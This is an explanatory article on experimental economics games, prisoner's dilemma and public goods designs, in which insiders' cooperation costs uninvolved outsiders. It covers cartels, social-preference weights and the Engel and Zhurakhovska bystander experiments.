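# Prisoner's dilemma and public goods games in which cooperation harms outsiders

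## What is a dilemma in which cooperation harms outsiders?

In a social dilemma, each person earns more by acting selfishly, but everyone would earn more if no one did. Researchers study these dilemmas by having volunteers play simple games for real money. In most of these games, the choices affect only the players' earnings, so cooperation benefits the whole group. A smaller set of experiments adds outsiders, who make no choices and lose money when the players cooperate. Real-world outsiders include customers when companies agree to keep prices high and downstream farmers when people upstream cooperate to build a dam.

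Insiders are the players who make choices and who gain when the other insiders cooperate. Outsiders make no choices, but the insiders' choices raise or lower their earnings. Economists call this effect an externality, or spillover. Almost every experiment of this kind adds a spillover to one of two standard games, the prisoner's dilemma or the linear public goods game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

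You and another player each choose, at the same time and without talking, to cooperate or defect. The table shows your earnings in dollars, using the amounts that van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman (2011) gave students at the University of South Carolina in *Not ‘Just the two of us’*.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
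| You defect | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

You earn more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each. Any four payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. Researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 is more than 5. It ensures that joint cooperation earns the most money in total, counting only the two players.

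Many people cooperate anyway, even when they play once with a stranger and have no reputation to build. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran eight versions of the game under neutral labels ("A" and "B"). Depending on the version, between 28% and 49% of students at the University of Nottingham cooperated. Among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, the range over two studies was 40% to 64%. Students cooperated most in a game where joint cooperation paid 500 points, joint defection paid 200, and defecting on a cooperator paid 600. They cooperated least where defecting on a cooperator paid 800 and joint defection still paid 400. A quarter of the students defected in all eight games, 8% cooperated in all eight, and the rest switched at least once.

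### The linear public goods game

A public goods game spreads the same conflict over a larger group and lets people cooperate by degrees. In the version that Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, used, four players each receive 20 tokens per round. A token you keep earns you 2 cents. A token you put into a common fund earns 1 cent for each of the four players, you included. Your earnings in cents are therefore

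2 × (tokens you keep) + 1 × (all tokens in the fund, whoever put them there).

What you earn in a round depends on the others, as the extreme cases show:

| | The other three contribute everything | The other three contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| You contribute all 20 tokens | 80 cents | 20 cents |
| You contribute nothing | 100 cents | 40 cents |

The payoffs follow the usual order, T > R > P > S, with values of 100, 80, 40 and 20. Economists measure the strength of the conflict by the marginal per capita return, which is what a contributed token pays back to its owner divided by what it would earn if kept. Here it is 1 cent divided by 2 cents, or 0.5. The game is a dilemma as long as this return is below 1, so that contributing costs the contributor money, and the return multiplied by the group size is above 1, so that contributing enriches the group. With four players, the product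 is 2, so each token doubles in value when contributed to the fund.

Groups usually begin by contributing around half of what they have. Over many rounds, contributions tend to fall, though seldom to zero. Researchers still argue about why people give anything. Delaney and Jacobson list altruism, a willingness to match others, and confusion about the rules among the proposed explanations. Confusion would fade as players gain experience.

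### Adding an outsider

Van der Iest and colleagues kept the dollar amounts from the first table and added a third person who could not affect the result. In one version this person earned more when the two players defected, and in another when they cooperated. Each total is the sum of the three people's earnings.

| Insiders' choices | Insiders earn | Outsider, if cooperation harms | Total | Outsider, if cooperation helps | Total |
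|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| One cooperates | 0 + 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Both defect | 1 + 1 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

An insider who cares only about money faces the same decision in both versions, but cooperation has opposite effects on the combined payoff of the insiders and the outsider. When cooperation helps the outsider, joint cooperation raises this total from $2 to $11. When it harms the outsider, the insiders gain $4 between them and the outsider loses $5, so the total is $1 lower than if both insiders had defected.

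"Cooperate" is a technical name for the move that lowers your own payoff and raises your partner's by more. In a game without outsiders, that move is also kind and creates the most wealth, so the technical and moral senses of the word are easy to confuse. Confusing them is a mistake when cooperation harms an outsider, because a player may defect to spare the outsider rather than out of greed, and a player who cooperates may be generous to a partner at the outsider's expense. Telling these players apart by the weight they give to each person's payoff requires a separate argument.

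Cooperation that harms outsiders can be good or bad on balance. It is net-harmful if outsiders lose more than insiders gain, as in the table. The public goods game of Delaney and Jacobson is a much harsher case. Each token put in the fund costs its owner 2 cents and pays the insiders 4 cents in total, so together they gain 2 cents. But each of two outsiders loses 3 cents, so the total falls by 4. If all four insiders contribute everything, they gain 160 cents in total and the outsiders lose 480. Cooperation is net-beneficial if outsiders lose but the total still rises. Christoph Engel and Bettina Rockenbach built such a public goods game in 2011, with "bystanders" whose losses were smaller than the group's gains. Refusing to cooperate in their game protects the bystanders but makes the total smaller, so it is a different moral choice from refusing in the harsher game.

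To measure how the harm affects behaviour, an experimenter needs a baseline condition in which insiders play the same game for the same payoffs, with no spillover to outsiders. Van der Iest and colleagues ran two baselines, one with no third person and one with a third person who received $2 whatever happened. The second controls for the possibility that players behave differently just because somebody else is involved.

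Price fixing is the standard real-life case. In *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2011), charging the monopoly price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. The sellers are jointly better off if they all keep to the cartel price, but each does best by undercutting while the others keep to it. Their cooperation harms buyers. Part of the buyers' loss becomes the sellers' profit. The rest is deadweight loss, which arises because some people give up a purchase that was worth more to them than it would have cost to make. This second part makes the textbook cartel harmful on net. *Conspiracy Against the Public* (Johnsen and Kvaløy, 2018) describes how the five largest producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, doubled the world price for several years and overcharged their customers by an estimated $140 million. Investigators taped a member saying, "Our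 competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." In the game's terms, laws against cartels are meant to make sellers defect.

Insiders' payoffs reveal little about how their cooperation affects outsiders. Each fishing boat gains by catching more than its share, but all of them lose if the stock collapses, so keeping to a quota is cooperation, just as keeping to a cartel price is. Van der Iest and colleagues compare the two to make this point, since a steady supply of fish, unlike a cartel price, is good for consumers too.

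People in a valley who pay towards a dam all benefit from the water, and each would rather the others paid, but farmland and ecosystems downstream may suffer. Whether the benefits exceed the harm depends on the river and the farms, and the people who decide have little reason to work it out. The people harmed can also live upstream. Delaney and Jacobson cite research by Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande on dams that flood the land of people without political connections while well-connected people downstream get the benefits. In both cases, the people harmed are outsiders because they have no say in the decision.

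### Three motives

Several motives besides greed and plain generosity can explain what people do in these games.

Conditional cooperation means cooperating if you expect or know that others will. In the first study by Gächter and colleagues, people who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves (the correlation was 0.48 among students and 0.41 among online workers). Delaney and Jacobson note that conditional cooperation puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Outsiders never make a move, so they can't do anything kind for an insider to return, and matching each other's contributions can keep insiders giving at the outsiders' expense.

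Inequity aversion is a dislike of earning less than others and, usually less strongly, of earning more. A cooperator who gets 0 while the partner gets 5 dislikes the inequality as well as the low payoff. The effect on how insiders treat outsiders depends on how much the outsiders already have. If they have no more than the insiders, harming them creates or widens a gap, so an inequity-averse insider should be less willing to contribute. Insiders who believe the outsiders are richer may want to contribute because doing so harms the outsiders.

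Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving people less than you believe they expect. A guilt-averse player finds it harder to defect on a partner who expects cooperation than on one who expects defection. But an outsider may be counting on the player too, so guilt can make cooperation more or less likely, depending on whose disappointment the player imagines.

### Where the design came from

Peregrine Schwartz-Shea and Randy Simmons, two political scientists in Utah, built the early versions of this dilemma in 1990 and 1991 because they were unhappy with how researchers interpreted the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In *Egoism, Parochialism, and Universalism*, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1991) explained that although defection looked like evidence of selfishness, cooperation could come from either of two norms. Universalism is the norm that people should restrain selfish impulses for the good of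 humanity, and parochialism is the norm that they owe cooperation to their own group. Someone following either norm would cooperate in a game with no outsiders, so Schwartz-Shea and Simmons had groups play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating took money away from a charity. The results depended on whether the groups could talk and how deserving the charity seemed.

Delaney and Jacobson noted that Schwartz-Shea and Simmons had not measured what difference the outsider's presence made, which requires a comparison with a game that has no outsider. They also preferred to use ordinary participants as outsiders, because a charity is an odd stand-in for the neighbour downstream. When they reviewed earlier experiments on this kind of harm in 2013, they discussed only the two Utah studies and the one by Engel and Rockenbach as closely related to their own.

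It seems strange that economists took so long, because they had been running experiments on price fixing since at least the early 1960s. Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, pooled the results of 140 publications and working papers on the subject. He illustrates the method with a 1963 study by Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel, in which 291 students played sellers. An assistant played the buyer and followed a fixed formula, a job that later experimenters mostly gave to a computer. In one market with three sellers, full competition would have meant selling 60 units and perfect collusion 30. If each seller had maximised profit given what the others did, they would have sold 45. The groups sold 48.1 on average, about twelve fewer than under full competition, but no real customer went without those units because the buyer was only following a formula.

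Using a formula in place of real buyers made sense when researchers wanted to know which features of a market, such as the number of sellers or what they know about each other's profits, make collusion more likely. Every group of sellers faced the same buyers, and the harm to consumers could be calculated. If sellers care only about profit, the presence of real buyers shouldn't change their behavior, but that assumption went untested for a long time. In 2018, Johnsen and Kvaløy knew of no collusion experiment in which third parties suffered an actual loss. They may have overstated this slightly, since Engel and Zhurakhovska had already run a prisoner's dilemma with cartels in mind, in which a third participant lost money when the insiders cooperated. But that experiment used only a table of payoffs and didn't mention a market, so it falls outside the collusion literature as usually defined.

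Engel and Zhurakhovska deliberately left the market out of their experiment. People know that price fixing is illegal, so a player who hears the words "seller" and "price" may defect for that reason and not because someone else loses. There is some support for this worry, as Engel reports from another of his experiments that people who learn they are competing in a market are significantly less likely to cooperate. Cotten, Li and Santore (2020), in *Social Preferences and Collusion*, kept a game with two sellers and changed the buyer instead. In one treatment the consumer was a real person who earned nothing when the sellers successfully colluded, and in the other it was a robot. The older experiments with computerised buyers were in effect all like the robot treatment, with no outsider to harm.

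The newer experiments also differ in how outsiders lose. Delaney and Jacobson's outsiders lose 3 cents for every token in the fund. In van der Iest and colleagues' game, no payoff is negative, and the outsider "loses" only by getting $0 instead of a possible $5. They avoided negative payoffs knowing that people may respond differently to losses. Johnsen and Kvaløy's outsider is a student organisation that receives 25 units each time a player defects, so cooperation withholds a donation. The organisation serves all students at the university, including the players, who therefore get a little of the money back.

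## When does cooperating show concern for everyone, and when only for partners?

Someone whose cooperation harms an outsider may not care about the outsider at all, or may care but think the partner's gain matters more than the outsider's loss. Economists try to tell these cases apart by working out how much weight a person gives to each payoff. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this research, Fehr and Charness (2024) say a person has social preferences if their utility depends on at least one other player's payoff as well as their own. Utility is a number that is higher for outcomes the person prefers.

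With one partner and one outsider, a simple version is

utility = own payoff + a × partner's payoff + b × outsider's payoff

If the weight a is 1, a dollar for your partner matters as much to you as a dollar of your own. If a is 0.5, it matters half as much, and if a is 0, it doesn't matter to you. If a is negative, you would pay something for your partner to have less.

Choices reveal these weights only when helping the other person lowers the chooser's own payoff. In a 2002 study by Charness and Matthew Rabin, half of the students preferred 375 for themselves and 750 for somebody else to 400 each. They gave up 25 to give the other person 350 more, so their weight on that person was at least 25/350, or about 0.07. When helping didn't lower their own payoff, 69% chose 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. This is weaker evidence of generosity, because somebody with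 a weight of zero would be equally happy with either option.

### One game, five kinds of player

Suppose you and a partner can each give up $3 to give the other $5. If you both do it, you each end up $2 ahead. If only you do it, you lose $3 and your partner gains $5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since you are always $3 better off keeping your money, but you both do better if you both give. Now add an outsider who loses h dollars for each gift. Cooperating changes your utility by

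−3 + 5a − hb

and you cooperate if the result is above zero. Your partner's choice doesn't appear in the formula because your gift has the same effects whether or not your partner gives too.

Each gift changes the total over all three people by 2 − h dollars, which is positive only when h is less than 2. In the baseline, h = 0 and each gift raises the total by $2. With h = 1, cooperation is net-beneficial because the total rises by $1 even though the outsider loses $1. With h = 4, cooperation is net-harmful because each gift lowers the total by $2.

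For a welfarist cooperator with a = 1 and b = 1, the formula gives −3 + 5 = 2 in the baseline, so the welfarist cooperates. With h = 1 it gives −3 + 5 − 1 = 1, and the welfarist still cooperates. With h = 4 it gives −3 + 5 − 4 = −2, and the welfarist defects. The table shows the same calculation for four other kinds of player.

| Player | a | b | Baseline (h = 0) | Net-beneficial (h = 1) | Net-harmful (h = 4) |
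|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | −3, defects | −3, defects | −3, defects |
| Coalitional | 1 | 0 | 2, cooperates | 2, cooperates | 2, cooperates |
| Welfarist | 1 | 1 | 2, cooperates | 1, cooperates | −2, defects |
| Strongly harm-averse | 1 | 3 | 2, cooperates | −1, defects | −10, defects |
| Gains from outsiders' losses | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5, defects | 0.5, cooperates | 3.5, cooperates |

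The coalitional cooperator is generous in the everyday sense, giving up $3 for a stranger in every version. When h = 4, the gift leaves the three people $2 poorer in total. The strongly harm-averse player cares more about the outsider than any other player in the table, but refuses to give when h = 1, even though the gift would make the group richer. The player who gains from outsiders' losses doesn't care about the partner enough to pay $3 for a $5 gift, so that player gives only when the gift also hurts the outsider.

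To keep their predictions simple, Van der Iest and colleagues instead assumed that a person feels the same way about partners and outsiders, so that a equals b, though they admitted that real preferences may be more nuanced. They also left the exact formula open, because if a prediction based on a specific formula failed, nobody could tell whether the motive or the formula was wrong. Under these assumptions, altruists should cooperate at least as much when the outsider is unaffected as when it loses, and at least as much when it benefits as when it is unaffected. Competitive people should do the reverse, and selfish people should behave the same way in all three cases.

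The assumption that people care equally about partners and outsiders excludes coalitional cooperators, who care only about their partners. These players behave the same way in every condition, as selfish players do, so anyone who looks only at the change between conditions would mistake them for selfish players. However, coalitional players cooperate in the baseline and selfish players don't.

### Why one harmful condition is not enough

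If an experimenter runs only the net-harmful version, selfish, welfarist and strongly harm-averse players all defect. Delaney and Jacobson point out this problem in their own public goods game. For each token contributed there, the contributor loses 1 cent on balance, the other insiders gain 3 between them and the outsiders lose 6, so a player contributes if

−1 + 3a − 6b

is above zero. A free rider, with both weights at zero, gets −1 and keeps the token. Somebody who cares equally about everyone gets −1 − 3a, which is below zero however much they care. Only players who put insiders ahead of outsiders have a reason to contribute. If b is 0, a must be above one third, and if they dislike the outsiders, a smaller a will do. Delaney and Jacobson therefore write that the game "aligns the actions of free-riders and egalitarian altruists". A player who keeps all 20 tokens could be the least caring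 person in the room or the most caring.

Many defectors may be free riders who could be mistaken for altruists. Fehr and Charness collect studies that sort people by their choices between an equal split and various unequal ones. Between 29% and 58% of people in the student samples counted as selfish, compared with 5% to 20% in samples of the wider population. If students play a net-harmful game, many could therefore defect without considering the outsider.

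Adding a baseline separates the selfish player, who defects in both conditions, from the welfarist, who cooperates in the baseline and defects when h = 4. The strongly harm-averse player makes the same choices as the welfarist in these two conditions, but defects when h = 1, while the welfarist cooperates. A design with just the baseline and h = 1 doesn't separate the welfarist from the coalitional cooperator, since both cooperate in each. All three conditions are necessary to tell all five players apart.

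Even then, the experimenter has to see each person's choices in all three conditions. Many experiments put each participant in only one condition and compare the share who cooperate. Suppose 60% cooperate in the baseline, 50% when h = 1 and 30% when h = 4. Here are two populations of 100 people that would produce those figures.

| Player | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 40 | 25 |
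| Coalitional | 30 | 15 |
| Welfarist | 20 | 20 |
| Strongly harm-averse | 10 | 25 |
| Gains from outsiders' losses | 0 | 15 |

Nobody in population A enjoys an outsider's loss, but about one person in seven in population B does. Average cooperation doesn't reveal these people because B also has more harm-averse people, who stop cooperating at the same point where those who enjoy the loss start. For the same reason, no change in average cooperation when the experimenter adds an outsider could mean that nobody cares about the outsider or that people care in opposite directions.

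### Most people fall between the types

The weights in the table are round numbers, and most people are less generous than the players there. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi that combined 297 estimates from 41 articles. Its two-person formula is (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff, where w depends on who is ahead. Dividing w by 1 − w converts it to the scale of a.

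| Experiments | a when you are ahead | a when you are behind |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | −0.35 |
| Dictator games only | 0.63 | −0.21 |

In a dictator game, one person divides money and the other has no say, so the choice reflects the divider's preferences more clearly than in games where each player has to guess what the other will do.

In the $3-for-$5 game, a person needs an a above 0.6 to cooperate in the baseline. In the dictator games, the average person's a is slightly above 0.6 when they are ahead, but the average over all experiments is below 0.6. Baseline cooperation in this game might therefore be so low that harming an outsider could hardly reduce it further. Lowering the cost of the gift to $1 would help, because an a above 0.2 would then be enough.

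Partial weights also make the patterns in the table harder to interpret. Suppose someone cares equally about the partner and the outsider but less than about themselves, so a and b both equal w. They cooperate if w × (5 − h) is above 3. With full weight, w = 1, they would stop cooperating when h reaches 2, where the total begins to fall. With w = 0.7, they stop at about h = 0.71, so they cooperate in the baseline and defect in both harmful versions, as the strongly harm-averse player does. With w = 0.5, they always defect and look selfish.

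The opposite mistake is also possible. A player with a = 0.7 and b = 0.2 cooperates in the baseline and when h = 1 but defects when h = 4, as a welfarist would. Yet this player cares less than a third as much about the outsider as about the partner, and would keep cooperating until h reached 2.5, past the point where cooperation starts to lower the total.

An experimenter can estimate the weights a player puts on the partner's gain (a) and the outsider's loss (b) in two steps. The first leaves the outsider out and raises the price of the gift until the player refuses. If the player will pay up to $3.50 to give a partner $5, a is 3.5/5, or 0.7. The second fixes the price at $3, brings in the outsider and raises the harm, h, until the player refuses again. If the player refuses at h = $0.71, b is (5 × 0.7 − 3)/0.71, or about 0.7, so the player treats partner and outsider alike. If the player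 refuses only at h = $2.50, b is 0.2, so the player gives the outsider less weight than the partner.

### Questions to ask about any design

In the gift game, each gift does its own damage to the outsider, but in many real cases the damage takes several people. Suppose the outsider loses $8 if both players cooperate and nothing otherwise, which is the same damage as two gifts at h = 4. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p expects cooperation to cost the outsider 8p dollars. The welfarist's formula becomes 2 − 8p, which is positive when p is below 0.25. So a welfarist who expects the partner to defect will cooperate, while an equally caring welfarist who expects the partner to cooperate will defect. The effect reverses if one cooperator is enough to cause the whole $8 loss. A welfarist who is more than 75% sure that the partner will cooperate will then cooperate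 too, because the outsider will probably lose the money anyway. Choices in designs like these depend on both beliefs about the partner and concern for the outsider. Van der Iest and colleagues' game has a mild version of this problem, since cooperating costs the outsider $3 if the other player defects and $2 if the other player cooperates.

It also matters whether cooperation raises or lowers the total payoff, outsiders included. A welfarist refuses to cooperate when the total falls, so a game of that kind can distinguish welfarists from coalitional cooperators. A game in which outsiders lose but the total rises distinguishes welfarists from people who avoid harm almost regardless of the gain. Delaney and Jacobson expected players with a moderate concern for efficiency to cooperate less as cooperation reduced the total more, and testing that requires losses of at least two sizes.

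Cooperation can make an outsider lose money or fail to gain it. In one game, the outsider starts with $10 and loses $4 for each player who cooperates. In another, the outsider starts with $2 and gains $4 for each player who defects. The outsider's final payoffs are identical, $2 if both players cooperate and $10 if both defect, so the formula treats the games as the same. Many people would not, because taking $4 from a stranger feels like doing harm, while declining to give $4 feels more like minding your own business. If that distinction affects behaviour, experiments that withhold a gain, like those of van der Iest and colleagues and of Johnsen and Kvaløy, will tend to find more cooperation than experiments that impose an equal loss.

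Finally, interpreting a player's choice requires knowing whether the outsider is richer or poorer than the insiders, and whether the insiders know. An inequity-averse player's b is positive if the outsider is poorer and negative if the outsider is richer. Suppose a player in the net-harmful game has a = 1 and the average b from the dictator games. If the outsider is poorer, b is 0.63, the formula gives about −0.5, and the player defects. If the outsider is richer, b is −0.21, the formula gives about 2.8, and the same player cooperates. A reader who didn't know how much money the outsider had would think this player was protecting outsiders in one game and trying to hurt them in the other.

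The evidence doesn't fit the formula neatly. In *We Are Not Alone* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2009), insiders contributed less whenever they risked falling behind the bystanders, whether contributions helped or hurt the bystanders. A negative b explains why people would not want to enrich somebody who is already ahead. But it also implies that they should be keener to contribute when doing so lowers that person's payoff, and they weren't. Engel and Rockenbach suggest that comparisons with the other insiders reduce contributions as well. People also gave less when a bystander was present but unaffected, which should make no difference under the formula because h is 0. This is a good reason to include an unaffected third person in a baseline, as van der Iest and colleagues did in one of theirs.

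### What the weights leave out

In the gift game, your beliefs about what your partner will do don't affect your choice if the weights are fixed, but they do if the weights depend on who is ahead. If your partner gives, giving too leaves you level at $2 each, while keeping your money puts you $8 ahead. If your partner keeps the money, giving leaves you $8 behind. With the average weights from dictator games, giving in the baseline is barely worthwhile if you expect your partner to give, and clearly not worthwhile otherwise. The average person would then be a conditional cooperator, but the margin is too thin to be sure of this from the estimates. So if adding an outsider lowers cooperation, players may have become more worried about the outsider or more pessimistic about their partner. An experimenter can separate these explanations by asking players what they would choose in response to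 each thing their partner might do.

Reciprocity can change the weights. Someone with an a of 0.4 defects in the baseline, but their a might rise to 1 once they learn that their partner has cooperated. Reciprocity can't raise b in the same way, because outsiders make no choices in the game. Fehr and Charness discuss reciprocity and guilt separately from preferences about who gets what, because reciprocity and guilt depend on what people believe about each other's intentions and expectations. Those beliefs form during the game, so they are hard to separate from the preferences.

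Delaney and Jacobson note that a selfish player may imitate a reciprocator to earn favours later. In a repeated game, a player with both weights at zero may therefore cooperate in all three conditions, so the table of types is reliable only for one-off games between strangers.

Some motives have more to do with a player's own risk than with anyone else's payoff. In *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) varied what players earned when both defected in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They explained cooperation by a combination of efficiency, conditional cooperation, fear and greed, some of which were statistically significant only after controlling for all the others. If an experiment measures only concern for the partner and the outsider, researchers may attribute to that concern choices that players made for fear of getting the worst payoff.

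People may also follow rules. Someone who believes it is wrong to harm a bystander for gain will cooperate in the baseline and defect when h is 1 or 4, as will a player with b = 3. But the player with b = 3 weighs the harm against the gains and will accept it if it is small enough. At h = 0.5 the formula gives −3 + 5 − 1.5 = 0.5, so that player cooperates, while the rule-follower still refuses. If the gift were worth $20 to the partner, the player with b = 3 would cooperate even at h = 4, and the rule-follower would again refuse. Delaney and Jacobson mention a different rule, a kind of majority vote in which a player sides with the four insiders because there are only two outsiders, regardless of how much each person loses.

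The weight b can also vary with who the outsiders are. Schwartz-Shea and Simmons called their groups' behaviour "discriminating universalism" because it depended on how deserving the outsiders seemed. A weight measured with an anonymous student as the outsider may not apply when the outsider is a charity or a customer.

The weight on the partner can also change. Johnsen and Kvaløy contrast theories of payoffs, which predict that harm to others makes collusion harder, with sociological theories in which insiders grow closer when outsiders would gain from a breakdown. Suppose a player puts no weight on the outsider (b = 0), and their weight on the partner, a, rises from 0.5 when nobody else is involved to 1 when an outsider stands to gain from the player's defection. They defect in the baseline and cooperate in both harmful conditions, as does the player in the table who gains from outsiders'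 losses, but this player bears the outsider no ill will. An experimenter could tell the two apart by removing the partner and offering each player the chance to pay $3 to make the outsider lose $4. The hostile player, with b = −1, values that loss at $4 and would pay, while the loyal player has no reason to.

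## Do people cooperate less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when a bystander pays?

The simplest test is a single game between two strangers. Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska ran two such experiments with the same payoffs. They concluded from the first that people cooperate no less when an outsider pays for it, but from the second that people do cooperate less.

### One cooperator is enough to cause the harm

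Two insiders choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If at least one cooperates, the outsider loses h euros.

| Insiders' choices | Insiders earn (€) | Outsider earns (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 + 5 | −h | 10 − h |
| One cooperates | 0 + 10 | −h | 10 − h |
| Both defect | 2.45 + 2.45 | 0 | 4.90 |

Engel and Zhurakhovska had two sellers of the same product in mind. If one seller keeps to the cartel price and the other charges a cent less, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, who still pay almost the cartel price. Customers escape the high price only if both sellers abandon it.

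The total is €10 − h if anyone cooperates and €4.90 if nobody does, so cooperation is net-beneficial when h is below €5.10 and net-harmful when h is above it. The two experiments used losses between €0.30 and €9.30, so they include both cases.

The effect of your cooperation depends on what your partner does. This table shows how much each person gains or loses if you cooperate rather than defect.

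| | You | Partner | Outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | −5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner defects | −2.45 | +7.55 | −h | 5.10 − h |

Your choice affects the outsider only if your partner defects. If your partner cooperates, the outsider loses h whatever you do, and you decide only whether you and your partner get €5 each or you take all €10. With weights a on the partner and b on the outsider, cooperating changes your utility by −5 + 5a if your partner cooperates and by −2.45 + 7.55a − hb if your partner defects. On these weights, someone who cares deeply about outsiders but feels sure that the partner will cooperate has no reason to react to h. The game therefore measures concern for outsiders rather poorly, and it does worse the more the players expect their partners to cooperate.

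### The first experiment

*Conditional Cooperation With Negative Externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2012) compared 48 insiders in a baseline condition with 48 insiders who chose whether to cooperate at each of a series of possible losses to the outsider, from €0.30 to €9.30. In the baseline, 21 insiders (43.75%) cooperated. In the other group, 16 (33.33%) cooperated when the outsider stood to lose €9.30.

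Cooperation fell as the bystander's loss grew, but it was not significantly lower than in the baseline at any single loss. (A difference is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.) The baseline and harm conditions used different groups of 48 people, and people vary a lot in how cooperative they are to begin with, which makes a difference between the groups harder to detect. The same 48 people faced both small and large losses, so the effect of a larger loss can be detected even if only a handful of them switch.

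The insiders' expectations changed much more than their behaviour did. They expected about 14 of 24 players (58%) to cooperate without harm, and about 7 (29%) with harm. Cooperation at the largest loss was only about 10 percentage points below the baseline, although the 29-point fall in expectations should have reduced it by a similar amount if insiders are conditional cooperators. As a result, when Engel and Zhurakhovska controlled for expectations, harm seemed to raise cooperation. They titled a 2012 paper *Harm on an innocent outsider as a lubricant of cooperation*.

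I would not put much weight on that second finding. If harming an outsider makes people more pessimistic about their partners, and that pessimism makes them defect, then a regression that holds expectations constant leaves out part of the effect of harm on cooperation. It estimates only whether equally optimistic people cooperate more or less when an outsider is harmed. That is worth knowing, but outsiders such as a cartel's customers are affected by the total change in cooperation.

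The insiders' own choices may also have influenced their guesses, since someone who has decided to cooperate has a motive to believe that others will too. The guesses would then partly result from the choices they are supposed to explain.

Engel and Zhurakhovska also gave their participants a dictator-style task, in which no partner's move affects the outcome. Choices in this task didn't predict who held back from cooperating when cooperation would harm an outsider. They should have if people put a stable weight on strangers' payoffs, so either the task measured something else, or people treat a stranger differently when sparing that stranger means letting a partner down.

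The biggest weakness of the first experiment is its small sample, which makes its finding of "no significant difference" inconclusive. With 48 people in each condition, the 10-point drop at the largest loss has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 30 points to a rise of 9. By a standard power calculation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 26 points, from 44% to 18%. Detecting a 10-point drop that reliably would have required around 340 insiders per condition.

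### The second experiment

The second experiment took place at the University of Bonn in February 2014. Zhurakhovska reported it in her doctoral thesis, *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas* (2014), in a chapter written with Engel. The payoffs were the same, but each insider now faced only one possible loss to the outsider: €0.30, €2.10 or €4.80. A separate group played the baseline, with no outsider. There were 188 insiders and 70 outsiders, nearly all of them students. Everyone received €10 for turning up, which covered any loss.

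After choosing, each insider guessed how many insiders in the session had cooperated, and earned €2 for an exact guess or €1 for a guess within two of the right number. The head counts and average guesses in this table were calculated from the percentages and regression results in the chapter.

| Outsider's loss | Cooperated | Share | Average guess | Change from baseline (points) | Change at equal guesses (points) |
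|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 24 of 48 | 50% | 50% | | |
| €0.30 | 17 of 48 | 35% | 43% | −14.6 | −7.9 |
| €2.10 | 9 of 44 | 20% | 41% | −29.6 | −21.1 |
| €4.80 | 6 of 48 | 13% | 44% | −37.5 | −32.4 |

The drops in cooperation at losses of €2.10 and €4.80 are significant with or without the control for guesses. The drop at €0.30 is not significant, though the sample is again too small to show that it is zero. Cooperation was also significantly lower at €4.80 than at €0.30, but it didn't differ significantly between neighbouring loss sizes.

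The guesses explain why controlling for expectations had such different results in the two experiments. In the first, insiders expected far less cooperation when an outsider stood to lose, but cooperated more than those expectations implied. In the second, they expected only slightly less cooperation, but many defected. At €4.80, they guessed that 44% would cooperate, and 13% did. They seem to have underestimated how much others would mind hurting somebody.

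The two insiders together gained €5.10 by cooperating, while the outsider lost between €0.30 and €4.80, so cooperation raised the three people's total payoff at all three losses. A strict welfarist would have cooperated just as readily at each loss. The insiders who stopped cooperating behaved more like the strongly harm-averse player, or like someone who cares about others, but less than about themselves.

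The baseline had no third person, so part of the drop in cooperation could come from the mere presence of somebody else. This doubt mainly concerns the €0.30 condition. A third person was present in all three harm conditions, so mere presence can't explain why cooperation fell from 35% at the smallest loss to 13% at the largest.

Engel and Zhurakhovska call their result welcome news for competition policy, because it suggests that the structure of a market alone may deter sellers from colluding. They rightly warn against extrapolating from students to firms. Cartel members usually deal with each other for years, and managers answer to owners who want profit. An experiment in which strangers meet once, under neutral labels, can show whether people are reluctant to cooperate at a bystander's expense, but it gives little evidence of whether that reluctance would persist among cartel members.

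### When it takes two to do the harm

The same insiders then played a second game with new partners, in which the outsider lost money only if both insiders cooperated. Either insider could now always protect the outsider by defecting. Engel and Zhurakhovska compare this game to a strike, which does damage only if enough people join.

| Outsider's loss | Cooperated when one cooperator causes harm | Cooperated when harm takes two |
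|---|---|---|
| €0.30 | 17 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| €2.10 | 9 of 44 | 10 of 44 |
| €4.80 | 6 of 48 | 2 of 48 |

Now even the smallest loss went with significantly less cooperation than in the baseline. At €4.80, only 4% of insiders cooperated.

This may not be the stronger evidence of concern for outsiders, because when only joint cooperation harms the outsider, a welfarist's choice depends on what the partner is likely to do. Cooperating lowers the total payoff by h if the partner cooperates and raises it by €5.10 if the partner defects, so a welfarist should cooperate if the chance that the partner cooperates is below 5.10/(5.10 + h). That threshold is 94% at a loss of €0.30, 71% at €2.10 and 52% at €4.80. The insiders' average guesses in this game, calculated as before, were between 34% and 40%. Welfarists with those expectations would have cooperated at every loss, but very few people did.

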